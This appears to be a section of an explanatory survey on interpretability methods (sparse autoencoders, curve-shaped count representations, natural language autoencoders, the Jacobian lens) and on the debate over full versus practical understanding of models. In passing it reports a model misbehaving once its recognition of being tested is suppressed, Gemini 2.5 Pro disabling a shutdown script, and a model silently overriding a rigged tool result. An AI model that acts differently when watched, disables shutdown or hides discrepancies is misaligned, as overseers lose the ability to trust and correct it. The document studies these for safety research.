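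For example, suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it searched hundreds of possible continuations and the chosen move came out better on average. The program has a variable for the move it chose, but it may have no variable for the reason, such as that the move protects the king, because the reason is spread over the whole search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls knowledge *tacit* when a system behaves as though it knew something that it doesn't represent anywhere.

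A network could also act as if it had a goal without having a feature that represents that goal. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, but no part of a bacterium represents reproduction as an aim. Similarly, a language model could tend to deceive people because of many small habits, without having a feature for deception. An auditor with a perfect list of the model's features could then still miss the tendency.

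Other variables might exist but be impossible to label on their own. Many programs have a counter that records how many times a step has been repeated. The counter matters to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network had a similar variable, the texts on which it was most active might look unrelated. A researcher would have to understand the surrounding circuit before labeling the variable, which reverses the order that the plan assumes.

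A feature's label can also leave out most of what needs explaining. Knowing that a model has a feature for Arabic doesn't show how the model recognises Arabic. It might only check for letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, and these two methods would fail on different texts.

None of this shows that language models have important knowledge they don't represent. Nobody has found a chess-style search inside one, and bacteria are a loose comparison. But a guarantee requires evidence that tacit knowledge doesn't matter, and the success of feature-finding methods can't provide it, because those methods find only what the network represents. The objection matters much less when the goal is to find examples. Someone who wants to know whether a model ever represents that it is being tested needs to find only one such feature.

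### Counting characters on a curve

Even when a network represents something, a single direction may be the wrong unit for describing it. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025) found geometric structure in how Claude 3.5 Haiku does a simple counting task. The model read text with lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, it has to track how many characters are in the current line and compare that number with the line width.

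The character count turned out to lie along a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the residual stream. A simplified version shows why a curve is useful. Put the counts from 0 to 90 on a half-circle of radius 1, with 2 degrees for each character. The dot product of count $n$ with the direction for 40 is then

$$\cos\big(2(n-40)^\circ\big),$$

which is 1 at 40 characters, 0.98 at 45 and 0.5 at 70. So a single dot product can detect that the count is near 40. If the counts lay on a straight line instead, every reading would keep rising or keep falling as the count increased, and none could be highest in the middle.

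A curve also makes comparison easy. Suppose the possible line widths lie on the same half-circle as the counts, and an attention head has to detect that five characters are left. It can rotate the counts by 10 degrees, so that each count lands on the point for a width five characters larger. A count of 75, for example, lands on the point for a width of 80. The dot product between the rotated count and the width is then largest when exactly five characters remain. The real curve is more complicated, but attention heads in the model do line up counts and widths at an offset.

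Dictionary features describe the same mechanism less simply. Several features cover the curve, each responding to a range of counts that overlaps with others. With ten features for the count and ten for the width, a researcher would see up to 100 connections between them instead of one rotation. Even if every label were correct, the researcher might not realise that the features represent a single quantity or that the head rotates the curve.

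This threatens the plan less than tacit knowledge does, because there is a count to find. But an ordinary SAE provides only the pieces of curves and other shapes. A useful inventory would also have to include the shapes themselves and record which dictionary features are pieces of the same shape.

### Full understanding or useful results?

Researchers draw different conclusions from these difficulties. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve looking inside the model.

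The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and now considers this partly a mistake. For months it measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations, and learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tests. The team had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better than others on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things. They were good for finding things the team had not expected, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

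Its main example of the alternative is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed never to misbehave but often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made the priority clear, the model always allowed the shutdown.

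Leo Gao argues for continuing to aim for full understanding. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, programmers quickly discover assumptions they didn't know they were making. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

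He also argues that people need to know why a safety method works to predict when it will stop working. Future AI systems may be very different from current ones, and a method found by trial and error could fail without warning. This objection applies to the Sonnet 4.5 example, because subtracting one direction worked there but might not work on a model that represented testing differently.

Gao thinks progress is real and measurable. The 2022 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" needed 26 whole attention heads, whereas his team's weight-sparse models perform roughly similar tasks in complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He acknowledges the comparison isn't quite fair, since the weight-sparse models were built to be simple. His next goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, from 2018.

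One objection is that nobody could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change it. A less certain answer would still be valuable, but self-repair and heads that suppress other heads' output make even that difficult to get. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the potential benefit makes it worth trying.

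Google DeepMind would judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, such as uncovering a goal that a model has learned to hide, and would welcome even a very complicated method if it verifiably worked. Gao instead looks for explanations that pass stricter tests of faithfulness. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests that he and others can devise. If years of work made circuits simpler but the scores stayed at zero, that would be a good reason to side with DeepMind.

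The disagreement is mostly about where additional researchers should work. DeepMind doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and Gao doesn't object to practical research. But the practical results are not encouraging for the plan to list every feature. They show that people can do useful things with a few features, which is very different from showing that no important feature is missing.

### Turning activations into text

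Two methods from 2026 read a model's activations without a dictionary of features. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) works somewhat like an SAE, but it describes each activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the language model. One turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training makes

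$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $R(z)$ is the recovered activation. Good descriptions should lead to good reconstructions. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Some early runs did end in garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

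The NLA's descriptions can help researchers find the cause of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In the test with the hidden motive, agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing any training data. The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the invented research paper.

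The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training doesn't make these less common. For example, an NLA might name a Korean king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims are more reliable when they describe general themes rather than details, or when they recur over several tokens. NLAs are therefore useful for suggesting ideas about what an activation contains, but not reliable enough to guarantee it. The copy that writes the descriptions is a full language model, so it can also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

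An NLA describes what the model represents at one point, but not how it computed that representation. It can still help to find a circuit, as in one case where researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and was relying on that answer.

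The researchers then made an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original question, before the tool had returned anything. When the model gave its final answer, it attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's. The researchers learned what to look for from the NLA, then found the mechanism from the features and their connections.

An NLA can also produce a direction for a concept. In one experiment, researchers took an NLA's description of a model's activations just before the model finished a rhyme, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words. They converted both versions of the description back into activations and steered the model with the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time. Such a direction could also be used in the formulas for finding attention heads, but the experiment used it only for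 steering.

NLAs are also limited by the compute they need. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### What the model is ready to say

The *Jacobian lens* is much cheaper. It asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calculates this with one matrix per layer:

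$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big).$$

The derivative measures how a small change at token $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the last layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. $J_\ell$ averages this derivative over 1,000 prompts, so it reflects the usual effect of an activation rather than its effect in one context. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one word or word piece in the vocabulary.

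When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model say it had been thinking of rugby. The lens also shows intermediate steps. When the model tried to work out 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

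Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Few SAE features line up with them, and the rest mostly represent syntax and other routine matters. But this small part of the activations can have a large effect. For an average concept, the part of its representation that the lens captures made up only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

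The result also suggests that a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. If 7% of a representation can determine what a model reports, a dictionary that explains 90% of the variance could still miss the part that matters for a given question.

The lens can help to locate attention heads, though not the heads for one particular concept. The researchers looked for heads whose OV circuits pass on the lens directions strongly and without confusing one word with another. This resembles the test for copying heads, except that it uses the lens directions in place of tokens. They selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers, set their outputs to zero, and did the same to random heads from the same layers:

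| Effect of the ablation | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens words that stay in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |

In another experiment, the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Ablating the selected heads reduced how often the model named the concept from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not reduce it. The selected heads evidently carry many different concepts from one token to another. A researcher would still have to trace the "soccer" feature to learn which of these heads carried it on a given prompt.

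The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also shows which concepts the model represents but not how the model computed them, and the paper does not establish what makes a concept visible to the lens.

Some information affects the model's behaviour without appearing in the lens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues text with a fixed line width, the number of characters in the line influences where it puts the line break, but that number appears in the lens only if the task requires the model to think about it. A harmful behaviour that had become automatic through training might stay hidden in the same way, so the paper doesn't claim that monitoring with the lens is enough to show that a model is safe.
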